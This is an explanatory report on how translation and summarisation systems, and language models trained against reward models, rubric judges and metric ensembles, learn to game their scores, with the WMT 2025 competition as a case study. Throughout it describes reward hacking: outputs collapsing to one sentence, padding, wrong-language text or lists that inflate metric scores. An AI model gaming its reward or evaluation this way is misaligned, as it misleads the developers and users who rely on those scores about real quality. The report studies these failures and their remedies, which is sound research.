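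For English–Japanese, four bilingual annotators scored 50 texts per system from 0 to 100. Reranking raised the average for every model size, from 45.7 to 62.2 for the smallest model and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest. The human reference translations scored 73.5. Tuning to one metric can therefore produce real gains, especially when the system's ordinary output is weak. The lexical metrics were again misleading, because they always ranked small models with many candidates below larger models with one, while the annotators sometimes scored the small models higher.

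The annotators rated only the outputs chosen from 1 and from 1,024 candidates, so their scores do not show where the improvement stopped. The English–Chinese metric scores in this table, for the model with 7 billion parameters, give a hint. Higher is better in every column, and ReMedy is another learned metric. The last row shows a version of the model that Tan and colleagues trained with a larger CometKiwi as the reward.

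| Version | BLEU | ReMedy | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 35.2 | 64.6 | −3.10 | 73.6 |
| Best of 8 | 35.8 | 66.6 | −2.52 | 77.0 |
| Best of 1,024 | 35.4 | 67.0 | −2.31 | 79.1 |
| Trained with CometKiwi as reward | 27.8 | 66.4 | −2.43 | 78.0 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 1,024 added 0.4 points on ReMedy but 2.1 on xCOMET, which is related to CometKiwi. The other model sizes in this comparison show the same pattern. Some of the later gain on xCOMET may therefore come from errors it shares with CometKiwi, though ReMedy and xCOMET have different scales and could also differ in how well they distinguish between good translations.

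The trained model scores about the same on the three learned metrics as the best of eight candidates, but its BLEU score is eight points lower. A benchmark with only learned metrics would miss this difference. Reranking can only choose among texts that the original model already produces, while training can move the model towards texts it would rarely have written. Human ratings are needed to tell whether those texts are freer translations or worse ones.

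For English–Icelandic, reading the output showed that most of the Qwen models wrote poor Icelandic, and that as the number of candidates grew, the translation with the highest CometKiwi score was more often partly in Chinese. For one sentence about prison oversight, when only one candidate was generated, it was garbled Icelandic and scored 0.30. The highest-scoring of 1,024 candidates scored 0.80 and was Chinese except for its first two letters. Scores on all the learned metrics rose steadily with the number of candidates, including those that compared the output with an Icelandic reference. BLEU and chrF++ scores fell sharply for every model but the largest, because Chinese characters match nothing in an Icelandic text.

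## What happens when a system is tuned to several metrics at once?

Developers who don't trust any single metric can tune a system to a combination of several. A trick that inflates one metric then helps only if it doesn't lose more on the others. Developers have tried this with translation metrics and with reward models, and the results depend mostly on whether the scores being combined have the same weaknesses.

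### One sentence that translated everything

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary systems for six translation directions and then fine-tuned copies of them, each with a different metric as the reward.

Most of the runs were stable, but tuning to BLEURT ruined the English–German system. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same garbled German hotel review, and for another 386, a copy that differed by one capital letter. BLEURT scored this review 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Tuning to BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, caused a similar failure in the German–English system, which often wrote only "Mallorca!" over and over.

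The training data contained many hotel reviews, so the system could easily produce such sentences. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT overrates these sentences because its own training data came partly from translation corpora with the same imbalance.

The failure was immediately visible in other metrics. While the average BLEURT score rose by 15%, BLEU fell to zero, and the average scores on BERTScore, COMET and UniTE (another learned metric) became negative. An average of BLEURT and one of these metrics would therefore have fallen, so Yan and colleagues repeated the training with two such combinations. They measured repetition by the entropy of the output sentences, which reaches its maximum of log₂ 3003 = 11.55 when all 3,003 sentences are different.

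| Training reward | Entropy of the output |
|---|---|
| BLEURT | 6.58 |
| BLEURT and BERTScore | 11.55 |
| BLEURT and COMET | 11.55 |
| Human references, for comparison | 11.55 |

A system that used only 96 different sentences equally often would have an entropy of 6.58. Both combinations removed the repetition. The combination with BERTScore did so even though BERTScore and BLEURT both use the language model BERT and their scores had a correlation of 0.82 for translation out of English. This is probably because BERTScore matches individual words, and a hotel review shares few words with an unrelated reference.

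Adding a second metric prevented the collapse, and so did mixing the BLEURT reward with the ordinary training objective. Yan and colleagues did not collect human ratings, and they warn that their method cannot reveal a defect that all the metrics share.

### Combining metrics to choose a translation

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* reports human ratings for MBR decoding with single metrics and with combinations of metrics. Using a single metric did not generally improve translations. In the experiment, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro generated 128 candidates for each text. For the simplest combinations, the system ranked the candidates by each metric and returned the one with the best average rank.

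Raters marked the errors in translations of 400 texts for each of six language pairs. The best method combined learned and lexical metrics, all with licences that allow commercial use. Across all languages, its translations had significantly fewer errors than those from greedy decoding, and it came first for five pairs. The table gives average error scores for two pairs by type of text, with lower scores being better. "Two MetricX versions" means that the reference-free version of MetricX picked 32 candidates and MBR with the ordinary version chose among them.

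| Text | Greedy | MetricX | CometKiwi | COMET-22 | Two MetricX versions | Varied combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 3.74 | 1.99 | 2.05 | 2.16 |
| English–German, user reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 4.07 | 3.90 | 3.09 | 2.81 |
| English–German, social media | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.87 | 1.13 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| English–German, speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 3.83 | 2.97 | 2.61 | 2.88 |
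| Chinese–English, news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 4.16 | 3.36 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| Chinese–English, user reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.62 | 2.45 | 2.39 | 2.06 |
| Chinese–English, manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.76 | 1.58 |

The varied combination beats greedy decoding on five of the seven types of text, while the pair of MetricX versions beats it on only two. Most of these differences are too small to be significant on their own, but they suggest that a second metric from the same family adds little protection. Adding xCOMET and CometKiwi to the combination does not clearly help either, as the larger combination beats greedy decoding on four types.

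One sentence from the Chinese test set shows how combining metrics can help. A seller says an order has not gone out yet but can ship in the afternoon. Selecting by MetricX or xCOMET alone gave a fluent translation in which the seller does not have the item in stock, which the rater marked as a serious error. CometKiwi and COMET-22 scored that version below the greedy decoding output, and an accurate translation had the better average rank. If CometKiwi and COMET-22 had also scored the mistranslation highly, averaging would have kept it.

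This is also a milder test than Yan and colleagues' training, because it used the metrics only to choose among 128 translations from an ordinary model.

### Two rewards for one summariser

Researchers trained models with several rewards well before the current generation of language models. In 2018, the usual reward for a summariser was ROUGE, which does not measure whether a summary is true. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, added two rewards. ROUGESal is a version of ROUGE that gives more weight to words that a separate model identifies as important. Entail is the average probability, according to a classifier, that a sentence of the summary follows from the reference summary.

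Entail had an obvious exploit, because a very short sentence contains little information that needs support. Pasunuru and Bansal therefore multiplied the score by the length of the summary divided by the length of the reference. A 10-word summary with a 50-word reference keeps a fifth of its score. But the formula has no upper limit, so a summary twice as long as the reference has its score doubled. The correction may therefore reward padding, which the second reward has to limit.

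To avoid choosing weights, they switched between the two rewards with each small batch of training examples. Over many batches, this works much like adding the rewards with equal weights, so a reward with a wider range of scores still has more influence. The table shows results on news articles.

| Training reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 39.41 | 36.07 | 18.27 |
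| ROUGE-L | 39.99 | 36.66 | 18.93 |
| Entail | 39.53 | 36.44 | 20.15 |
| ROUGESal | 40.36 | 37.00 | 19.84 |
| ROUGESal and Entail | 40.43 | 37.10 | 20.02 |

The combination is best or nearly best in every column, so the two rewards did not conflict. But these metrics all compare summaries with the same references that the rewards used, so they are a poor check for gaming. When people judged summaries of 100 articles, they found the combined model's more relevant than an earlier system's in 55 cases and less relevant in 34. Pasunuru and Bansal did not have people compare the combined model with the models trained on one reward, so it is unclear whether the second reward reduced gaming.

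### Ensembles of reward models

Later work replaced hand-made rewards with reward models trained on human preferences. Training against a reward model can cause over-optimisation, in which the model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the text levels off and then falls. One remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models into one.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores from several reward models. The mean rule averages them, the worst-case rule takes the lowest, and the uncertainty-weighted rule subtracts λ times their variance from the mean, which penalises texts on which the reward models disagree. This invented example uses λ = 0.5, which worked best in the paper's reranking tests.

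| Text | Five scores | True quality | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fools one model | 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B: honest | 4.5 from all five | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| C: fools all five | 6 from all five | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean rule ranks the worse of A and B higher, while the other two rules rank the better one higher. All three rules rank C first, although it is the worst of the three texts.

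Coste and colleagues tested the rules using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. This model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained five smaller reward models, typically with 44 million parameters, on the labels. The five differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of a few parameters and the order of the training examples. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

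In the first test, the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. The large model scored these answers about 30% higher than those chosen by a single small model, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean rule still over-optimised when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final quality. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also found that quality rises and then falls when a system is tuned to a single reward model.

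 One reward model with three output layers worked about as well there as three separate ones, which makes an ensemble much cheaper to run.

Coste and colleagues' set-up favours ensembles because the small models learned from the same large model that later judged the results. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models for each task and model size.

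All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 outputs, they made different choices more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more often, and they overrated one another's choices.

The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models and used them to rerank summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary output. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the comparisons, those chosen by an ensemble with shared pretraining won 87.3%, and those chosen by an ensemble with varied pretraining won 90%. In reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles that had varied pretraining.

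The choice of rule made little difference. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the worst-case rule was generally no better. The worst-case rule can also fail because preference data show only which of two answers is better. A reward model could add 10 points to every answer to one question without changing any preference. Its score would then never be the lowest, so the rule would never use it. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training the reward models to keep their scores close to zero.

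Several exploits survived even with varied pretraining:

| Task | What the ensemble's reward did to the output |
|---|---|
| Replies by an assistant | About 50% contained lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the preference data |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | They became twice as long and copied much more from the post |
| News summaries, rewarded for factual consistency | They became shorter and left out numbers |

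People had shown only a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying, but training greatly amplified both. The ensemble could not correct this because its members agreed. Averaging the five reward models also produced as many lists, even though only three of them did so when used alone. The news summaries have the same problem that Pasunuru and Bansal encountered five years earlier, since a summary with few details contains little that could be wrong.

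Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles of reward models signal uncertainty well for texts like those in their training data, but not for very different ones. Training can lead a model to produce these very different texts, and all the reward models may be wrong about them in the same direction.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a mathematical account of both outcomes. Suppose training maximises a reward r minus λ times the KL divergence from the original model. The best possible result gives each text y a probability proportional to

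(original probability of y) × e^(r(y)/λ).

If the reward overrates a text by one point, that text becomes e^(1/λ) times too probable compared with an accurately scored one. The factor is about 7 when λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 when λ = 0.1, so a small scoring error can dominate when the penalty is weak.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues then consider n reward models drawn independently from the same source, such as repeated training runs. As n grows, a model trained on their average reward approaches the model that training on the source's expected reward would produce, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the expected reward equals true quality, gaming disappears as n grows. If every run tends to overrate lists, the trained model still ends up writing too many lists. As in the shared-error model, averaging removes only the independent part of the error. They proved this for the best possible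 training result and did not run new experiments on ensembles.

### Stopping each reward in time

The members of an ensemble are all meant to measure the same thing, while a composite reward adds up scores for different qualities. GEM's metrics could be combined this way. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studies when such a reward stops being useful.

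In one study, researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One was METEOR, which measures overlap with the real next line. The other was whether a classifier found the same intent, such as asking a question, in the generated and real lines. They judged the results by an average of several other metrics of wording and diversity. When they trained on one reward at a time, this evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the turning point the reward's proxy point.

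A system tuned to two rewards cannot simply reuse the proxy points found for each reward separately. METEOR and the intent score are correlated, so raising one also changes the other, and the best combination of values differed from the two separate proxy points. Adding a metric to a composite reward can therefore change how far the existing metrics can safely be raised.

Their remedy replaces fixed weights with targets. In one version, the model stays as close as possible to its original behaviour while each reward i reaches its proxy point θᵢ. Training maximises

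−KL + Σ μᵢ(vᵢ − θᵢ),

where vᵢ is the model's average score on reward i and μᵢ is an adjustable weight. While a score is below its target, its weight rises. Once the score exceeds the target, the weight falls, and the model gains less and less from raising it further. In another version, the weight can become negative, which pushes an excessive score back down.

The constraints prevented over-optimisation in these experiments and improved the evaluation score. But finding the proxy points requires measuring quality reliably, either across several training runs or at intervals during one. Moskovitz and colleagues measured quality with other metrics, so their results show that the model avoided gaming two metrics at the expense of the rest, but don't show whether people liked its replies more.

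Researchers still use this approach. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies it to a single learned reward model and chooses the most cautious proxy point from several runs. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies training with one main objective and minimum scores on the others. Such minimums stop a model from sacrificing one quality for another, but unlike proxy points, they set no upper limit on the main score.

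### Rubrics

Many developers now build rewards from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. An LLM judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. According to Gehrmann, Google used rubric scores alongside learned reward models to train Gemini 2.5. One judge usually scores every criterion, so an error in the judge can affect all of them, even in a rubric that seems to combine twenty metrics.

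Adding up item scores also lets easy points make up for hard ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this problem in an AI agent whose reward combined correctness with good conduct, such as citing evidence and avoiding unnecessary steps. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and four conduct items earn a quarter of a point each. A wrong answer with perfect conduct then scores the same as a correct answer that meets none of the conduct items. Because good conduct is often easier to learn than correctness, the model gains those points while its correctness declines. Rewarding conduct only when the answer is correct would prevent this, but it requires a reliable test of correctness, which rarely exists for summaries or conversations.

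*Rubric Dropout* (2026) examines a related weakness, which is that many rubrics repeat generic items such as "well-organized" that a model can satisfy with the same template every time. It proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model cannot count on any particular item. However, if all criteria have equal weight, a template still earns the same average reward over many steps, although its reward at any one step is less predictable.

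*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most informative test so far, separates errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. One LLM judge provided the training reward, and three judges from different model families then evaluated the results. When the training judge was weak, the model learned to win credit for criteria that the other three judges scored as unmet. A stronger training judge greatly reduced this but did not end it.

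Better judging did not help with qualities missing from the rubric. Judges that used the rubric scored the trained model above the original, while judges without a rubric preferred the original. Adding judges cannot solve this problem if they all use the same incomplete rubric. The evaluation relied on LLMs throughout, so it does not show which model people would have preferred.

It is also hard to tell from ordinary training runs which flaw a model has exploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore introduces a testbed in which researchers can give the judge a known bias, watch whether the model learns to exploit it, and then check whether a detection method finds the exploit.

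### Do several LLM judges make the same mistakes?

A panel of judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Pombal and colleagues note that LLM judges tend to favour text from their own model family, which is one reason to choose judges from several families. But models from different companies can still share errors.

Gehrmann asked several language models whether news summaries contained only information from the original articles, and compared the answers with human judgements of 7,793 summaries. The models were correct about 70% to 74% of the time. Two of the strongest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, gave the same answer in 89% of cases, while human raters agreed in 73%.

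These figures allow a rough estimate of the shared error. If each model is right 72% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 8% of summaries (0.28 × 0.28), and they would agree on about 60%. To agree on 89%, they must both be wrong on about 22%. When one is wrong, the other is therefore also wrong about 80% of the time, so checking with the second model seldom helps.

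Some of these shared mistakes may be mistakes by the human raters, who often disagreed, so the estimate is probably too high. It is still consistent with the finding that a panel of nine LLM judges was equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. A developer who rewards a model for satisfying both Gemini and GPT-5 is using much closer to one independent judge than two.

### Should metrics and reward models be the same thing?

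Gehrmann argues that researchers who develop metrics and those who develop reward models should share methods, because the two groups mostly ignore each other's work. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other.

Two small experiments show the drawbacks of this. The first used difficult examples from a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the better of two translations. The benchmark's paper had concluded that such cases need more sophisticated methods, but it had not tested any translation metrics. Gehrmann tried CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with only 550 million parameters.

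| Judge | German–English | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

CometKiwi was the most accurate for translation into Chinese and nearly the most accurate into German, but it did much worse on translation into English. In the second experiment, on news summaries, a metric trained for that task had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, while the best language model reached 0.50.

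Metrics researchers can also learn from work on reward models. In a 2025 study cited by Gehrmann, Evan Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's pessimistic scores predict the quality of the models trained on it better than its average scores do. Suppose one reward model is right 95%, 95% and 50% of the time on three kinds of task, and another is right 75% of the time on each. The first has the higher average, 80% against 75%, but it does no better than chance on the third kind of task, and training can exploit that weakness.

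This finding is consistent with the poor results of the worst-case rule in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. That rule takes the lowest of several reward models' scores for a text, so it cannot detect a mistake they all make. Frick and colleagues' approach can find such a mistake because it compares a reward model with human preferences and looks for where the model does badly. For a benchmark like GEM, this suggests checking a metric's accuracy separately for each task and language, and giving the worst results more attention than the average.

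Gehrmann nevertheless opposes merging the two fields, because of Goodhart's law. If the same few models both train and evaluate every system, developers will all optimise for those models' weaknesses, and no separate measure will remain to reveal them. Reward models also reflect choices that suit one company's product, such as which requests to refuse, which makes them poor general metrics. Keeping training and evaluation models separate is easier inside one company than in a public competition, where teams can train on the organisers' metrics, as some did with an LLM judge before WMT's 2025 ranking.

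## What happened when a translation competition ranked systems by five metrics?

The WMT competition is a useful field test of whether several metrics together resist gaming. Each year the organisers collect new texts, score every system's translations with metrics, and have people rate many of them. In 2025, some teams had trained their systems on metrics closely related to the organisers' own, so the human ratings show how well a combination of five metrics resisted gaming.

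### The 2025 competition

Thirty-six teams entered, and the organisers added 24 other systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and three online translation services. Kocmi and colleagues chose recent texts where they could, to keep them out of the systems' training data. They used news from February 2025, social media threads from March and April, an amateur story published in April, and YouTube videos with automatic transcripts. For news, social media and speech, they also estimated how hard each text was to translate and kept the hardest. Systems received whole documents, divided into segments of about 100 words.

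The organisers picked AUTORANK's five metrics because they expected each to fail differently. A poor reference translation can mislead MetricX and xCOMET, but it does not affect CometKiwi or the two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which don't use references. CometKiwi can give a high score to fluent text in the wrong language, so the judges' prompt, GEMBA-ESA, names the target language. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had shown that these metrics work, the organisers used only chrF++.

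Metrics had already influenced many of the entries. Eleven teams reported using MBR decoding, and nine reported using quality estimation. The organisers had published CometKiwi scores for the recommended training data to help teams filter it.

AUTORANK selected roughly 18 systems for each human evaluation. Eight of those places went to the best "constrained" systems, which have public weights and at most 20 billion parameters.

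For 14 language pairs, annotators used the ESA protocol, in which they mark the errors in a translation before scoring it. Marking errors first should make the scores more consistent. Annotators saw each translation in its document, along with the video or screenshot if there was one. Each segment got two ratings, and each system got about 400 ratings per language pair.

For English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, professional translators used the MQM protocol and also assigned each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar. A translation without errors scores 0 in MQM, and all others score below that.

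### The automatic winner and the human ratings

Shy-hunyuan-MT, which Tencent's Hunyuan team built, came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people rated. Human raters scored it highest among the machine systems in only one of those 15, English–Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group of machine systems in 14 of the 16 pairs.

The table gives results for eight language pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking. The human ranks count the professional translators as one more entrant. A range such as 2–4 means that the ratings do not clearly separate a system from its neighbours.

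| From English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT: human rank | Shy-hunyuan-MT: human score | Gemini: automatic rank | Gemini: human rank | Gemini: human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean (MQM) | 1–3 | −2.5 | 2 | 1–3 | −2.7 |
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 3 | 1–4 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 2 | 1 | 88.7 |
| Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 2 (tied) | 6–11 | 83.8 |
| Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 2 | 2 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 2 | 2 | 77.6 |
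| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 3 | 2–4 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 8 | 4 | 60.6 |

Across the 15 pairs, Shy-hunyuan-MT's median rank by human score was fourth among about 18 machine systems, so it deserved a high AUTORANK ranking but usually not the first place it received. AUTORANK failed much worse on Egyptian Arabic, where people found translations from the system it ranked first almost worthless.

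The exception in the automatic ranking was Bhojpuri, where Shy-hunyuan-MT came 21st of 35 on chrF++ and last of the 18 machine systems that people rated. Even there, chrF++ badly understated how poor its translations were. It scored 28.8 and a system called IRB-MT scored 28.9, but their human scores were 1.7 and 59.6.

### What Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained on

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe how they built the system. They first trained it on parallel texts and on WMT data from 2015 to 2024. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

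r = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × xCOMET + 0.4 × DeepSeek,

where DeepSeek is a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3. The finished model produced five candidates for each text, using different random seeds and search settings. A second model, trained with the same reward, then selected one candidate or combined them into a new translation. The metrics therefore influenced both the translations the system could produce and the one it submitted.

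The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes the training of the team's closely related public model. The reward used xCOMET-XXL, a larger version of the xCOMET in AUTORANK, and the DeepSeek judge used a prompt adapted from GEMBA, the same family as the organisers' prompt. The team also used CometKiwi and a GEMBA judge to filter training data. Of the five metrics in AUTORANK, only MetricX has no reported relative in the training of either model.

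The team knew these rewards had weaknesses, so it added a reward for translating technical terms correctly, which xCOMET might not account for. It also added a penalty for repetition, because the models had started to repeat themselves late in reinforcement learning. Both changes address specific weaknesses, but neither would correct a general bias that xCOMET and the judge share.

Zheng and colleagues listed alignment with both evaluation metrics and human preferences among their aims. The organisers had included LLM judges partly to reduce the bias towards systems that rerank their output with learned metrics, but by 2025 teams were optimising for the judges too. The organisers warned in the preliminary ranking that this could inflate scores.

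The automatic result served as publicity before any human ratings came out. The abstract of the *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report*, from September 2025, advertises first place in 30 of 31 language pairs without mentioning that the ranking came from metrics alone. Zheng and colleagues even claim first place in all 31, although their table gives an AUTORANK of 11.5 for Bhojpuri.

### Where the five metrics went wrong

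The organisers published the scores, so readers can check each metric against the human ratings. This table gives the correlation between systems' metric scores and their human scores for two language pairs, with 19 machine systems for Czech and 18 for Egyptian Arabic. A positive number means systems with better metric scores tended to get better human scores.

| Metric | English–Czech | English–Egyptian Arabic |
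|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Command A as judge | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| MetricX | 0.51 | −0.52 |
| xCOMET | 0.43 | −0.59 |
| CometKiwi | 0.28 | −0.87 |
| AUTORANK | 0.80 | −0.29 |

In both pairs, either judge alone would have matched the human ranking better than AUTORANK did, because the three learned metrics together moved the total away from that ranking. AUTORANK had helped choose which systems people rated. This narrowed the range of its scores among those systems and probably makes its correlations look worse than they would across all entrants, but it cannot easily explain why three metrics ranked the Arabic systems roughly in reverse.

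A likely reason is that many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect that the task required. Nine of the 18 machine systems scored below 4 out of 100, and the three annotators agreed closely. Kocmi and colleagues note that QE metrics would probably miss this error because they usually receive no information about the target language.

Combining different kinds of metric also had the expected benefit in at least one case, where an LLM judge offset a misleadingly high xCOMET score. Laniqo, a system that used both MBR and quality estimation, had the second-highest xCOMET score for Czech, at 0.608, compared with 0.574 for Gemini. Human evaluators scored Laniqo at 66.1 and Gemini at 88.7. The GPT-4.1 judge also scored Laniqo far below Gemini, at 69.9 against 91.5, so Laniqo did not reach the top of AUTORANK.

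The judges were less reliable in some other languages. The organisers had both judges score the human reference translations, which annotators also rated as if they came from a competing system. This table compares those results to Shy-hunyuan-MT's, with the two judges' scores averaged.

| From English into | Judges: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Judges: human translation | People: Shy-hunyuan-MT | People: human translation |
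|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 77.8 | 72.9 | 63.2 | 87.5 |
| Estonian | 83.3 | 76.7 | 70.3 | 83.1 |
| Japanese | 85.9 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 89.2 |

In all three languages, the judges scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above the human translation, while people scored the human translation at least nine points higher. This is probably partly because Command A was not designed for Icelandic or Estonian. It scored the Icelandic human translation 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. But Command A does support Japanese, and training with a similar judge may also have raised Shy-hunyuan-MT's scores.

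Averages over a whole test set don't show how often the metrics conflict. For each paragraph, Kocmi and colleagues ranked the systems by each metric and divided each ranking into ten equal groups. In 56% of cases, two metrics placed the same translation at least four groups apart, and in 24% at least six groups apart. Among the most serious conflicts, xCOMET and the Command A judge were at opposite extremes in about 22,100 cases, the most of any pair, and the two judges were in about 9,600, the fewest.

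The organisers suspected that some metrics were rewarding systems for copying the source text, but found no consistent pattern. In a controlled test, CometKiwi gave human references an average score of 0.55 and untranslated text only 0.23. The conflicts therefore show that the metrics make different errors on many individual paragraphs, but not which metric is right.

### Gaming or ordinary error?

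Kocmi and colleagues say Shy-hunyuan-MT's training reward may explain why its human rank was lower than its automatic rank. They add that other systems also ranked lower in the human evaluation. At least some of these had used metrics in training or reranking. In2x, for example, used MBR and ranked second in the automatic evaluation for English–Japanese, but 9–16 in the human evaluation.

Ordinary metric error could also explain part of the difference. Researchers have mostly tested the learned metrics on sentences, but the organisers applied them to whole paragraphs. Lavie and colleagues suggested that harder and longer texts had affected metric results that year. The metrics also scored one paragraph at a time, so they could not penalise a translation for being inconsistent with the rest of the document. For speech, the metrics used an automatic transcript containing mistakes, while annotators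 watched the video. A system that corrected a mistake in the transcript could therefore score lower on the metrics but higher with annotators.

Random errors also tend to inflate the top score, but they should produce different winners in different language pairs. The same system came first in 30 of 31 pairs, so something about its translations must have consistently raised its metric scores. It was also a good system, which helps explain its high rank but not why the metrics overrated it.

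The training reward is the most obvious cause. The style of the training data is another possible cause, because Zheng and colleagues also taught the model to imitate translations by several large language models. Separating the two would require training the same model without the metric rewards and having people rate both versions. A correction such as MINTADJUST would be difficult to apply because it needs other metrics that the tuning has not distorted.

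Two versions of Cohere's Command A provide a rough comparison of this kind. The organisers ran the ordinary model, and Cohere entered CommandA-WMT, which it had tuned for translation and which used MBR. People rated both versions in eight language pairs:

| Language pair | AUTORANK, ordinary → tuned (lower is better) | Human score, ordinary → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
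| English–Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English–Korean (MQM) | 6.0 → 2.9 | −4.7 → −4.3 |
| English–Maasai | 7.9 → 6.4 | 1.3 → 1.5 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

AUTORANK improved in all eight language pairs and the human score in six, so the tuning usually improved the translations as well as the metric scores. But the size of the AUTORANK gain poorly predicted the change in the human score. AUTORANK improved by about three places for both Czech–Ukrainian and Czech–German, while the human score rose by 2.3 points in one and fell by 1.2 in the other.

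For Egyptian Arabic, the tuned version scored higher on four of the five metrics, including the judge based on Command A, and lower only on the GPT-4.1 judge, at 75.4 compared with 80.0. A developer who relied on a majority of the metrics would have replaced a good system with a much worse one. The tuned version probably wrote more Modern Standard Arabic, but a system could make that mistake without metric tuning. Command R7B and Aya Expanse 8B, two general models that the organisers ran without tuning them for the competition, also scored below 4.

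Other evidence shows that Shy-hunyuan-MT's quality was real. It was the best constrained system in 10 language pairs, and for English–Russian and English–Czech only Gemini beat it. A translation researcher found that the official error markings for Serbian were inconsistent and re-annotated nine versions of each of 40 documents. Gemini, Shy-hunyuan-MT, GPT-4.1 and the human translation were almost always at the top. Of the 15 error-free segments, Gemini produced seven, Shy-hunyuan-MT five and the human translators three.

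Optimising for metrics does not always lower a system's human ranking, either. Alibaba's Algharb also used MBR and quality estimation. *Marco Large Translation Model at WMT2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes its "quality-aware training and decoding". For English–Chinese, Algharb came fourth in the automatic ranking and first in the human one. However, the human ratings for that pair are rather noisy. On a shared set of texts, the 39 annotators' ratings had an average correlation with one another of only 0.23.

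Shy-hunyuan-MT seems to have been a very good small system, but its training probably also inflated its metric scores. The competition does not show how much of the inflation came from the reward.

### From 2024 to 2026

Something similar happened in 2024, when AUTORANK combined only two metrics, versions of MetricX and CometKiwi. Tower, which had used MBR with COMET, led the automatic ranking, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall with human raters. For 2025 the organisers added xCOMET and two LLM judges and changed the formula, but a system tuned to related metrics still came first. The two years had different texts, systems and languages, so we can't tell from them whether the extra metrics reduced the problem.

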